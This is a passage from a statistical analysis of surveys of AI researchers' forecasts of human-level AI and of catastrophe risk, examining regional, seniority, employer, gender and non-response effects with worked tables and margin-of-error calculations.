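The difference over surveillance is much more certain statistically. Respondents educated in Europe rated it 0.42 points more important than those educated in Asia, a gap of nearly four standard errors. Answers followed the same pattern when Zhang and colleagues asked whether respondents supported researchers developing surveillance tools for their country's intelligence agencies. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the average was −0.52 for Europe, −0.03 for Asia and +0.21 for China.

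In 2019, average importance ratings across all 13 issues did not differ significantly between respondents educated in China, the United States and Europe. These groups differed more clearly in which risks they thought important than in how worried they were overall.

The figures for China are weak evidence about researchers working there. Only 17 to 31 people educated in China rated each issue, and most of them probably worked elsewhere, since 39% of all respondents had a first degree from Asia but only 12% worked there. People doing research in the United States or China were also asked how much they trusted one of the two countries' militaries, and only 10 of the 126 answers came from researchers in China. Zhang and colleagues also warn in their forecasting paper that using where someone earned their first degree as a proxy for nationality can misclassify up to 20% of people.

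## What could explain the differences between regions?

People who took their first degree in Asia may differ from other respondents in age, specialism, first language and where they now live. Any of these differences could produce earlier HLMI forecasts even if place of study had no influence. Grace and colleagues report the 2023 results one trait at a time and publish no model that adjusts for several traits together. The best evidence on the cause of the gap therefore comes from the smaller 2016 and 2019 surveys, which did adjust.

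### How another trait can create a regional gap

Statisticians call it confounding when two groups give different answers because they differ in a third trait that is associated with those answers. The table shows 200 invented researchers, 100 educated in Asia and 100 elsewhere. Each figure is the average number of years until the date by which a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance of being achieved.

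| | Educated in Asia | Educated elsewhere | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early-career | 18 years (75 people) | 20 years (30 people) | 2 years |
| Senior | 38 years (25 people) | 40 years (70 people) | 2 years |
| Everyone | 23 years | 34 years | 11 years |

In this example, the overall gap is 11 years, but the gap between people at the same career stage is only two. The other nine years arise because early-career researchers expect HLMI sooner wherever they studied, and the Asian group has more of them.

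A trait can explain a gap in this way only if it is unevenly spread between the regions and also goes with earlier or later forecasts. Regression can hold several such traits fixed at once. For the 2023 survey, the model might be:

log(T) = a + b·Asia + c·(time in field) + d·(amount of thought) + e·(framing) + error

Here T is the number of years until a respondent's 50% date, and Asia is 1 for respondents whose first degree is from Asia and 0 for everyone else. An analyst would fit the model with only the Asia term, then add the other terms and see how far b moved towards zero.

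The main obstacle is sample size, because the published comparison by time in field covers only 208 people. If the Asian group's dates are typically 38% sooner, as the averaged curves suggest, an estimate from 208 people could fall anywhere from about 11% to 56% sooner, judging by the spread of individual answers in 2016. That is precise enough to detect a gap, but not to tell whether an adjustment had halved it.

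Public code by Adamczewski, an outside analyst, could be a starting point for an adjusted model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, split public AI Impacts data by undergraduate region, so at least one of the public datasets includes that variable.

### Career stage

The Asian group may be younger or newer to AI than the other groups. Grace and colleagues don't publish career stage by region for 2023, so it is unclear whether career stage differs between regions, as it must to confound the comparison.

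The second condition looks doubtful. In the 2016 regression, Grace and colleagues measured seniority as years since starting a PhD. Respondents one standard deviation more senior gave dates only about 10% later, and the margin of error included no difference. Even at the top of that margin, a group one standard deviation less senior would have given dates only about 30% sooner. The Asian group's dates were 65% sooner than the North American group's after the adjustment for seniority.

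In the 2019 survey, by contrast, researchers with more years since their first degree gave slightly earlier forecasts, but this too could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues controlled for years since the degree in both of their models that included region. Their larger model also controlled for citations, type of workplace, conference, question framing and familiarity with AI safety research. The estimate for Asia barely moved, whereas it should have shrunk towards zero if any of these factors had been creating the gap. The estimate is imprecise, but there is no sign that career stage or professional background accounts for the gap.

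Career stage might matter more for attitudes to risk. According to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as did researchers educated in North America. If the Asian group is younger, its youth should make it more sympathetic, so the regional difference would be larger among researchers at the same career stage.

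### Subfield and venue

Publication venue is very unlikely to explain the regional gap. The gap also appeared in 2016 and 2019, when the surveys covered only NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, the difference between venues was only a quarter of a year, far too small to produce an 11-year gap between regions even if each region had published at entirely different venues.

The effect of subfield is harder to judge, because researchers at the same conference work on different problems. If people educated in Asia are more likely to work in an area where progress has been fast, such as image recognition in the early 2010s, they might expect human-level AI sooner because of what they have seen in their own work.

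Some indirect evidence suggests that specialism makes little difference. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 result with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked AI and robotics experts an almost identical question. The median date was 2065 for roboticists, 2061 for AI experts and 2057 for the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey. The three groups have very different specialisms, but their medians differ by only eight years, compared with 44 years between Asia and North America.

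The 2023 survey's data could support a better test. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from these answers and found that the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years, but they don't give this figure by region. If the Asian group's areas would also reach human level sooner, faster progress in those areas may explain part of the HLMI gap. If the figure is the same across regions, the gap must come from how respondents extrapolate from their own area to "every task".

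Adjusting for subfield could also make a real effect of region look smaller. Studying in Asia might steer people into fast-moving subfields, and working in those subfields might make them expect HLMI sooner. Subfield would then be one of the ways place of study affects forecasts.

### Attitudes in the society where someone grew up

Polls tend to find more public enthusiasm for AI in much of Asia than in North America or Europe. If researchers share the attitudes of the society they grew up in, those from Asia should be more optimistic about AI's effects, and they might also expect it to advance faster. The 2023 answers on long-run impact fit the prediction of greater optimism. The Asian group's higher median probability of extinction doesn't fit it, although that gap may be small.

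General enthusiasm about AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the regional gap in predicted dates. Zhang and colleagues' larger model included how good or bad each respondent expected HLMI to be for humanity. Optimists did not give noticeably earlier dates, and the regional gap remained when optimism was held fixed. A narrower belief, such as confidence that researchers usually overcome technical obstacles, could still differ between regions.

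Researchers may also not think like the public in their home countries. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers from many countries and 825 US adults about AI that can feel and perceive. Among the US adults, 41% agreed that developers should never build such systems, compared with 17% of the researchers. This gap may partly reflect region, because only 15% of the researchers came from North America. The two groups still gave similar forecasts, with a median of 2050 for a 50% chance that such systems would exist.

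The 2016 regression also suggests that the Asian group may not be the unusual one. Respondents educated in North America, and to a lesser extent in Europe, gave late dates. Those educated in the Middle East gave dates about 20% sooner than the Asian group, and those from the remaining small regions about 23% sooner. These last two groups were tiny, so neither difference from Asia means much. But an explanation based on something specific to Asian societies would have to account for the similar answers from other parts of the world.

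The link between national opinion and researchers' forecasts remains untested. Comparing countries would test it better than comparing continents, because "Asia" combines countries with very different politics and public opinion. If national attitudes affect forecasts, researchers from countries that are enthusiastic about AI should give earlier dates than those from wary ones, within Asia as well as outside it. Grace and colleagues published separate curves in 2016 for the four countries with the most respondents, too few for this comparison. The 2023 survey might have enough respondents to add a few more countries.

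### Working in a second language

All the surveys were in English, and many respondents grew up speaking another language. A respondent might read "every task" as "most tasks", which would make their HLMI date earlier. They might also give "severe disempowerment" a milder sense than the survey's designers intended, which would raise their extinction estimate.

If this explanation is right, respondents educated in Europe should answer more like the Asian group than the North American one, because many of them also work in a second language. Their answers fell between those of the two groups in both 2016 and 2019, although the 2019 estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from either.

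The 2016 answers give some support to the idea that some Asian respondents read the definition of HLMI more loosely. The Asian group put the automation of all occupations (FAOL) about 3.5 times as far away as HLMI, while the North American group put it 2.3 times as far. That would happen if some Asian respondents set a lower bar for "every task" than for "all occupations", although the FAOL figures are based on few answers. The regional gap was smaller in 2019, when the definition of HLMI used a 90% threshold and left less room for interpretation, but the margins of error are too wide to attribute the change to the new wording.

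If vague wording caused the gap, the gap should be largest for abstract questions and smallest for concrete ones. The 2016 answers on occupations only partly fit that pattern. The ratio between the North American and Asian dates was larger for retail salespeople (2.0) than for FAOL (1.6), but the two regions' dates for truck drivers were almost the same.

Few respondents reported trouble understanding the 2023 questions. Some questions offered "I don't understand" as an answer, and at most 22 of about 1,350 people chose it for any one future scenario. But people who misread a question usually don't know it, so these answers rule out only confusion that respondents noticed.

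Two checks on the 2023 data would help explain the regional differences. AI Impacts discarded illogical forecasts from 206 people, and a higher rate of such errors in one region would suggest that respondents there had more difficulty with the questions. Researchers could also compare the regional gap in extinction estimates across the three wordings. To test the effect of language directly, a future survey could randomly assign bilingual respondents to answer in English or in their first language. Any difference between the two groups' answers would then come from the language or the translation.

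### Migration, and where people live now

These comparisons group researchers by where they took their undergraduate degree, which is a poor guide to where they work. Someone who studied in Beijing and now works in California counts as Asian, and someone who grew up in Beijing but studied in Toronto counts as North American. The category therefore mixes upbringing, education and, for those who stayed, current workplace.

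The 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues recorded both where respondents came from and where they lived, which shows how much people move. The team invited 10,550 randomly selected researchers from the same population as the 2023 survey, and about 6% of those who received the invitation took part.

| Region | Came from (2024 survey) | First degree (2023 survey) | Lived in (2024 survey) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
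| Asia | 49% | 39% | 18% |
| Europe | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| North America | 15% | 26% | 45% |

Of the 265 researchers who came from Asia, at least 167 (63%) must have been living elsewhere, because only 98 respondents lived in Asia. At least two thirds of those living in North America came from another region. Europe's share of respondents is about the same by region of origin as by region of residence, but similar numbers could have moved in and out.

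The figures for first degrees fall between those for origin and residence, which suggests that some people left Asia before university. That comparison is less certain because different people answered the two surveys. The 2024 list of regions also had no category for the Middle East, so researchers from Iran or Israel probably counted as Asian.

Such mismatches would make any effect of upbringing look smaller than it is. Zhang and colleagues give one person in five as the upper limit for misclassification. If that share of each of two groups belonged in the other, the measured gap would be 60% of the real one. An 11-year gap by place of study could then reflect a gap of about 18 years by upbringing.

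Migration can also help separate the possible causes. The next table shows the HLMI forecasts that each cause would produce on its own.

| Cause of the gap | From Asia, works there | From Asia, works in North America | From North America, works there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upbringing | Early | Early | Late |
| Present workplace | Early | Late | Late |
| Who emigrates | Late | Early | Late |

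Where researchers work now probably doesn't explain the whole regional gap. People working in Asia probably make up little more than a third of the Asian group. If only they gave early dates, producing the entire gap would require their averaged forecast to reach 50% after about 9 years, compared with 29 years for everyone else, using the simple curves from earlier. A difference that large between researchers in the same field is hard to believe.

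Emigration could make answers differ between regions even without any difference in culture. Researchers who move from Asia to an American lab have usually competed for a place and left home, and people who expect AI to transform the world soon may be more willing to do so. Someone who grew up near the lab can join it with less conviction about AI. The survey may also underrepresent researchers who stayed in Asia, because people there were less likely to respond.

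None of these surveys has published forecasts by both origin and residence. Zhang and colleagues knew where their respondents worked in 2019, but their forecasting models included only the type of workplace, and at most about 35 of the people in those models worked in Asia. Dreksler and colleagues know the origin and residence of over 500 researchers, but they asked about subjective experience rather than HLMI. They also plan to remove demographic details from the public data to protect respondents' anonymity, so only their team could make the comparison. For HLMI, the simplest solution would be for AI Impacts to ask every respondent in a future wave where they grew up and where they work now.

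## Do senior and highly cited researchers answer differently?

Career stage does not seem to explain the gap between regions, but many readers would give more weight to people with longer records, and the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their main area of AI for only five years. Neither citations nor time in the field made a statistically significant difference to HLMI forecasts, but the groups were so small that the comparison could easily have missed a gap as wide as the one between regions. Researchers with more years in the field looked slightly less worried about catastrophe. This could be a real trend or could reflect the answers of a couple of dozen people.

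### Forecasts of human-level AI

Grace and colleagues divided respondents into quarters by citation count and, separately, by time in field, then averaged the HLMI curves within each quarter. The citation quarters contain 53, 56, 63 and 57 people (229 in total), and the time-in-field quarters contain 65, 36, 48 and 59 (208 in total). Both totals are far below the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI, apparently because the team had these details for only a small sample.

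The paper reports only that neither variable had "a significant effect". It doesn't name the test or give a 50% date for any quarter, so readers can check little beyond how large a difference the comparison could have detected.

For a percentage p estimated from n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 50% and n at 57, the margin is 13 points either way. The height of an averaged curve in a given year is an average of people's probabilities, and its margin is at most this wide. It is somewhat narrower if few people answer close to 0% or 100%, so the margins below are upper limits.

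The table converts these margins into years, assuming that a group's real 50% date is 24 years away, like the whole sample's, and that its curve has the simple shape used in earlier sections.

| Group | People | Margin of error | Where the measured 50% date could fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest time-in-field quarter | 36 | ±16 points | 14 to 38 years away |
| Typical citation quarter | 57 | ±13 points | 16 to 34 years away |
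| A quarter of everyone who forecast HLMI | 428 | ±5 points | 21 to 27 years away |

Two quarters of researchers, grouped by citation count, could hold identical views and still have 50% dates more than a decade apart, or hold quite different views and have the same date.

Suppose the most and least cited quarters were as far apart as the regional groups, with one reaching 50% after 18 years and the other after 29. In year 24 their curves would be about 17 points apart. With 57 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is up to 18 points, because both groups contribute error. The comparison's chance of detecting this gap, called its power, would be only about 40% to 70%, depending on how widely individual answers vary. A comparison between the regional groups, which had 624 and 985 people, would almost always detect it.

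The non-significant result is good evidence against an enormous gap, such as senior researchers expecting HLMI 40 years later than junior ones, but it is very little evidence for or against a gap of five or ten years. If the team had citation counts for everyone who forecast HLMI, each citation quarter would have about 430 people, and the comparison would have a better than even chance of detecting a gap half as wide as the regional one. Looking up citation counts for 1,714 people is a lot of work, but a future survey could ask respondents to pick a range for theirs.

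Sorting people into quarters also loses information, because it treats everyone within a quarter as the same. A regression that uses each person's actual count would get more information from the same 229 answers.

### What the earlier surveys add

Zhang and colleagues ran that kind of regression on their 2019 survey. In their largest model, more highly cited researchers gave dates about 9% later, with a 95% range from 13% sooner to 36% later. Researchers with more years since their first degree gave dates about 7% sooner, with a range from 21% sooner to 11% later. Either effect could be zero. Judging by the standard errors, both figures are for a difference of one standard deviation in citations or years, although the paper doesn't say so.

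In the 2016 survey, more senior researchers gave slightly later dates. The effect changed sign between the two surveys, as usually happens when the real effect is small.

It is harder to say how small the effect is. The most and least senior quarters of a group are typically about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so a modest effect per standard deviation can mean a much larger gap between them. On the 2019 estimate, the most senior quarter would give dates about 16% sooner than the least senior, with a range from 46% sooner to 29% later. Combining the two surveys narrows that range to roughly a third in either direction, or about eight years on a date 24 years away. This rough calculation assumes that years since starting a PhD and years since a first degree measure the same thing.

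The 2019 survey also included 49 people who had answered the same questions in 2016. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date from each year's newly recruited sample moved only from 2058 to 2060. Perhaps people give later dates as they gain experience.

The details don't support that reading, though, because a tendency to grow more cautious with age should show up however the question is asked. Among the 22 people with the fixed-years framing, the average probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 42% to 25%. The 27 people with the fixed-probabilities framing moved slightly the other way, and their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI went from 47 years away to 40. The overall change was not statistically significant.

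### Estimates of catastrophe

More data is available on risk, though in an awkward form. On January 30, 2024, a few weeks after the preprint, AI Impacts added a table to the survey's web page in answer to a question about how seniority affects the results. The concern was that senior people are busier and less likely to take part, and researchers with over 1,000 citations were indeed less likely to respond. The table gives the share of each group that saw at least a 5% chance of HLMI having an "extremely bad" long-run impact.

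| Group | Gave at least 5% to "extremely bad" | Smallest group that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All participants | 57.8% | (2,704 answered) |
| 100+ citations | 62.3% | 53 |
| 1,000+ citations | 59.0% | 39 |
| 10,000+ citations | 56.3% | 16 |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% | 68 |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% | 65 |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% | 53 |
| In current field 5+ years | 54.4% | 57 |
| In current field 10+ years | 51.4% | 35 |
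| In current field 20+ years | 48.0% | 25 |

The published table doesn't give group sizes, so the last column shows the smallest group that could produce each percentage. Ten people, for instance, can produce 50% or 60% but not 56.3%. The calculation also accounts for the fact that people with 10,000 citations are among those with 1,000 and those with 100. The real groups are probably larger, especially the broad ones.

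The group with 10,000+ citations had at least 16 people. If there were exactly 16, then nine gave at least 5%. The only other sizes below 71 that fit the reported percentage are 32, 48 and 64. Sixteen would be 4% of the 369 people in the looked-up sample, a believable share for researchers that widely cited. With 16 people, the margin of error is about 24 points either way, and one more answer of at least 5% would have raised the figure to 62.5%, about the same as for the 100+ group.

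Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had "little effect" on this estimate. That is fair as a defence of the headline result, because more than half of respondents in eight of the nine groups gave at least 5%, so those groups' medians are at least 5%. The exception is researchers with 20 or more years in the field, of whom 48.0% gave at least 5%. If that group had 25 members, one changed answer would have brought its median up to 5%. But "little effect" is too strong as a general statement about seniority, because a fall from 57.8% to 48.0% would matter if it were real.

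### Do researchers worry less the longer they stay?

The time-in-field figures fall steadily, from 57.8% for everyone to 54.4% for researchers with 5+ years in the field, 51.4% for 10+ years and 48.0% for 20+ years. These groups are nested, so everyone with 20 years in the field also counts towards the 10+ and 5+ figures. Because the figures are not independent, their steady decline is weaker evidence of a trend with experience than it seems.

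Results for separate bands would be easier to interpret, but calculating them requires group sizes. The next table uses invented sizes that reproduce all the published percentages and put about half of the respondents at five years or more, consistent with the median of five.

| Time in field | Invented size | Published share for this band and all longer ones | Implied share for this band alone |
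| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5 years | 165 | 57.8% | 61% |
| 5–9 years | 99 | 54.4% | 57% |
| 10–19 years | 45 | 51.4% | 53% |
| 20+ years | 25 | 48.0% | 48% |

On these numbers, the newest and most experienced researchers differ by 13 points. The first and last rows of the published figures differ by 10 points because the groups are nested.

Nesting can also make a trend appear where there is none. If only the 25 people with 20 or more years had differed, and everyone else had answered like the whole sample, the published figures for groups of the same sizes would have been 57.8%, 56.3%, 54.3% and 48.0%. These figures seem to show a gradual decline, but it would come entirely from those 25 people.

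A standard test for a trend across the four time-in-field bands gives a p-value of about 0.14 with these invented group sizes. If time in field made no difference, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about one time in seven, so this is only weak evidence of a trend. The result depends heavily on how many people the table covers. The 334 people assumed here are roughly what one would expect if 208 of them also gave a usable HLMI forecast. If the table instead covered most of the 2,704 people who answered the impact question, the same percentages would show a trend far too strong to be chance. Adding the number of people in each band to the published table would settle this.

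Another problem is that the 57.8% starting point covers all participants, while the other rows cover only people whose time in the field the team knew. Nobody has published the overall share for those people. If it were 55%, much of the apparent decline would disappear.

The rows for PhD start dates are a partial check. Their cut-offs of 2018, 2013 and 2003 are 5, 10 and 20 years before the survey, so they match the time-in-field rows.

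| Experience by 2023 | By PhD start | By time in field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5+ years | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| 10+ years | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| 20+ years | 54.7% | 48.0% |

The figures in both columns fall, but the PhD figures are four to seven points higher throughout and stay close to the overall 57.8% until the last row. Two such similar measures shouldn't differ by that much unless the groups are small or contain different people, and both may be true. The PhD figures exclude people without a PhD, and someone who started a PhD in 2000 but changed fields in 2020 counts as experienced on one measure and new on the other. So experience in general may matter less than having stayed in one field.

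### Why citations and years might point different ways

The citation rows don't follow the same pattern. Researchers with 100 or more citations were more worried than the whole sample (62.3% against 57.8%). If the researchers whose citations were looked up resembled everyone else, those with fewer than 100 must have been less worried. Above 100 citations, worry falls as the threshold rises. If all these differences are real, worry is highest among researchers with moderate citation counts. But with about 200 people in the 100+ group, the margin of error would be around seven points, so the 4.5-point difference from the whole sample could be chance.

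If the difference is real, it may be because citations depend on research area as well as career length. They build up fastest in popular areas, so a researcher who joined a language-model project in 2020 may have more citations than someone who has spent 20 years on a quieter topic. People in fast-moving areas may also have heard more about risks from advanced AI. The group with fewer than 100 citations probably includes many students with one or two papers, who may not have thought about the question much.

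The decline with time in the field could have several causes too. Long-serving researchers have seen confident predictions about AI fail, and newer ones joined when the dangers of AI were already a public topic. Doubt that HLMI will ever arrive shouldn't matter, because the question asked respondents to assume that it will. Expecting it to arrive late could matter, since that would leave more time to make it safe, but neither the 2023 quarters nor the earlier regressions show that senior researchers expect it later.

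Evidence from outside this table is thin and mixed. In the Effective Altruism Forum analysis, early-career researchers were more sympathetic to alignment research, which fits a decline in worry with time. A 2023 Generation Lab poll, cited by Grace and colleagues, asked 216 computer science professors, a mostly senior group, where "we will land with AI in the end". About 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% were pessimistic. In the 2023 survey, 68% of all respondents thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones. The questions are too different for a close comparison, but the professors don't seem distinctly more optimistic or pessimistic than the much younger researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

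## Do industry and academic researchers differ, and does it matter who declined to answer?

Industry and academic researchers gave nearly the same answers in the 2023 survey, though industry researchers were slightly more optimistic. Industry researchers were much less likely to take part, as were women and highly cited authors. Adjusting for these differences in participation would barely change the main results, but no adjustment can correct for people who declined because of what they think about AI.

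### Industry and academia

Grace and colleagues give the median answers of each group to the long-run impact question and the extinction questions.

| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar (separate question) | 5% | 5% |

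Industry and academic researchers differ only on the two good outcomes. On the optimism scale from +2 to −2, industry researchers score about 0.4 and academics about 0.3, based on rescaled medians. That gap is less than half the gap between regions.

Industry's median of 12.75%, like the 17.5% in the regional table, is probably the midpoint of two different answers. If those answers were 10% and 15.5%, one more answer of 10% would have lowered industry's median to 10%, the same as academia's.

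The paper doesn't give the size of either group. If the employer data cover only the 369 respondents whose details the team looked up, and a fifth of them worked in industry, the industry group had about 74 people. The shares of the two groups giving at least a 10% chance of extinction would then have to differ by about 13 points to be statistically significant. So the equal medians are good evidence that typical answers were similar in the two groups, but there could still be a moderate difference in the share of people who were very worried.

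There are no published HLMI dates broken down by employer. Grace and colleagues report that respondents' characteristics were generally not associated with their beliefs about HLMI, and name only gender and region as exceptions.

Pew Research Center found a larger difference in *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, published in 2025. Among AI experts in the United States, 63% of those at private companies expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 55% of those at colleges and universities. When about 60% of each group gives the same answer, an 8-point gap can be distinguished from chance only if each group has at least about 290 people.

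Both surveys found people in industry a little more optimistic, although one asked about humanity in the long run and the other about the United States over 20 years. People who expect AI to do good may be keener to work at companies that build it, and working there may make people more optimistic. Neither survey can separate these effects. Academics may also distrust the companies more than the technology. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, university experts were much more likely than industry experts to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly.

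### Men and women

Gender made a much bigger difference than employer among the American experts.

| Share of experts expecting a positive impact from AI on | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States overall | 63% | 36% |
| School education | 68% | 42% |
| The environment | 43% | 18% |
| Medical care | 89% | 72% |
| The economy | 74% | 57% |

The 27-point gap in the first row is wide enough to detect in a sample of 25 men and 25 women. It could also explain part of the 8-point employer gap if universities employ a larger share of women than companies do. But that share would have to be about 30 percentage points higher at universities to explain the whole gap (0.30 × 27 ≈ 8), so a real difference between sectors probably remains.

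In the 2023 survey, by contrast, women gave lower probabilities than men to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The American women were less positive than the men and more likely to expect either a negative impact (23% against 12%) or an equal mix of good and bad (36% against 19%). The two results are compatible, because someone can expect AI to do moderate harm while thinking extinction very unlikely.

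The 2023 finding is the weaker of the two. Grace and colleagues publish no figures for it, and only around one in ten of the people whose details they looked up were women, which would be about 37 respondents. Women must have made up about a quarter of the experts in the American survey, because 63% of men, 36% of women and 56% of experts overall expected a positive impact.

### Frontier laboratories and other companies

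The 2023 results put all industry researchers in one group. Some work for the few companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that build the most capable general-purpose models and are often called frontier laboratories. Others work for banks, chip designers or car makers. The industry median is therefore weak evidence of what researchers at frontier laboratories think.

For example, suppose 100 industry respondents include ten from frontier laboratories, and eight of those ten and 38 of the other 90 give at least a 10% chance of extinction. That makes 46 out of 100, so the industry median could still be 5%, even though most of the frontier staff gave at least 10%.

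*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did record the difference. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 227 whose employer it lists, 102 worked at universities, nine at frontier AI companies and 30 at other companies.

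The main results are for the whole panel, and splitting them by employer would reveal little about frontier staff. With nine people, one changed answer moves a percentage by 11 points. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. If the nine were typical, only one to five of them would have rated any given risk. The Delphi method also encourages people to revise their answers after seeing everyone else's, which would shrink any difference between employers, so the first-round answers would give the fairest comparison.

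The panel's estimates aren't comparable with the extinction figures from 2023 either, because Saeri and colleagues asked about the next five years and counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic. They warn that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

### Who declined to take part

About 85% of the researchers who received an invitation to the 2023 survey did not respond. That is normal for a survey of this kind. The response rate was 17% in the 2022 survey and 20% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. In the preprint, they also mention a survey of life scientists with a 15.7% response rate.

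A low response rate causes bias only if the people who respond have different views from those who don't. The team looked up samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and compared them for signs of this.

The published figures use two different measures. Industry researchers were 61% as *common* among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as *likely to respond* as the average invited researcher, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The two measures are easy to convert. If a group is *r* times as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and 15% of everyone responds, its response rate relative to the average is

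r / (0.15r + 0.85)

For industry, this is 0.61 / 0.94, or about 65%.

| Group | Response rate relative to average | Approximate response rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone invited | 100% | 15% |
| Industry researchers | 65% | 10% |
| Women | 70% | 10% |
| Authors with 1,000+ citations | 69% | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% | 13% |

Three groups responded at about two thirds of the average rate, so Grace and colleagues are generous when they write in the JAIR abstract that most groups responded at similar rates. But these figures are uncertain. If one in ten of the 369 respondents were women, the 66% figure for women could be anywhere from about 45% to 95%.

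### What happens if the answers are reweighted?

Reweighting corrects for uneven response by counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily. This moves the overall average by roughly the increase in a group's share of the sample times the gap between that group's average answer and everyone else's.

Region matters most here because it has the clearest link with HLMI forecasts. Researchers with a first degree from Asia made up 39% of the regional comparison. If they were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, their share of everyone invited would be 39% / 0.84, or about 46%. Their forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else's, so giving them seven more percentage points of weight would bring the overall date forward by about 0.07 × 11 = 0.8 years. Combining the two groups' simple curves with the new weights gives almost the same answer.

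This is a rough estimate, partly because the 84% seems to apply to people who live in Asia, while the 11 years applies to people who studied there. Only 18% of respondents to the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues lived in Asia. If only those people need extra weight, the overall date would move by about a third of a year. Either way, the adjustment is far smaller than the 17-year difference between the two framings of the HLMI question.

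The same method works for gender and employer, with the American survey's gaps standing in for the unpublished ones from 2023.

| Group | Share of respondents | Share after reweighting | Assumed gap | Effect on the overall share of optimists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 10% | 14% | 27 points less likely to be optimistic | Down about 1 point |
| Industry researchers | 20% (assumed) | 31% | 8 points more likely to be optimistic | Up about 1 point |

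These two effects would roughly cancel. Reweighting is even less likely to change the median estimates of extinction risk. Industry and academic researchers both had a median of 5%, so any mixture of the two groups would have that median too. Reweighting by region could change it in principle, because the Asian median was 10%. But giving the Asian group seven more percentage points of weight would raise the overall median to 10% only if the share of that group answering 10% or more were about 40 percentage points higher than the share of everyone else, a far larger gap than the regional medians suggest.

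### Does it matter which venues the researchers published at?

The quarter-year gap on HLMI between NeurIPS and ICML authors and those at the four added venues was typical. Of the 38 milestones compared, 35 differed by less than seven months, and the differences went in both directions. The exceptions were full automation of labor (about six years), beating professional testers at all Atari games (four and a half years) and telephone banking (just over one year).

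It is slightly unclear what the figures compare. According to its caption, the table compares the two original venues with the four new ones, but Grace and colleagues write elsewhere that NeurIPS and ICML authors resembled the *full sample*, which includes them. If the table uses the full sample, the gaps between the two sets of authors would be about 2.4 times as large as those shown, because NeurIPS and ICML authors are 58% of the total. The gap for HLMI would still be only about seven months.

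Adding the new venues therefore can't explain why the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The comparison is little help in judging the effect of non-response, though, because it covers only people who opened the survey.

### What reweighting can't fix

Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the people who responded have the same views as those who didn't. That assumption fails if opinions about AI affect who takes part.

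Suppose the team invites 1,000 academics, and 400 of them are worried about AI. If 20% of the worried ones respond and 10% of the others do, 80 worried academics and 60 others would respond. The results would show 57% of academics as worried when the real figure is 40%. Giving academics more or less weight would not correct that figure, because the error is within the group.

A fairly small effect of this kind could change one of the survey's main findings, that 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The next table shows what the share among everyone invited would be if such people had been more likely to respond than others.

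| How much more likely the worried were to respond | Real share giving at least 5% |
| --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 58% |
| 1.4 times | 49% |
| 2 times | 41% |
| 3 times | 31% |

If worried researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the real median would fall below 5%. That would take response rates of only about 17% among the worried and 13% among everyone else, a smaller difference than the one between industry researchers and the average. Nobody knows whether such a difference existed, and worried researchers could instead have been less likely to respond. But even if they were three times as likely to respond, nearly a third of researchers would still have given at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. So the finding that many researchers take the risk seriously is much more reliable than the exact median.

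### How well did the safeguards work?

Grace and colleagues report no evidence of strong participation bias. Their main safeguard was a vague invitation, which made it hard for people to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. But the emails linked to earlier waves of the survey and named some of the team, along with AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn. Anyone who followed the links or remembered an earlier wave could have guessed that the survey would ask about catastrophe. The team acknowledges this and says it had become more likely because the earlier surveys had attracted a lot of public attention.

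The payment was probably more effective. The team first tested it on two random groups, each with 5% of the email addresses, and offered $50 to only one. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Money can attract people with no particular interest in the subject, which should make respondents more typical. But $50 probably matters more to a student than to a well-paid engineer or a busy professor, which may be one reason industry researchers and highly cited authors were less likely to respond. In some countries, people could only have the money donated to charity.

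The team also sent an announcement before the survey and at least four reminders. Most people received their invitation on October 15 and had nine days to respond. Reminders help reach busy or forgetful people, but probably do little to persuade those who object to the survey itself.

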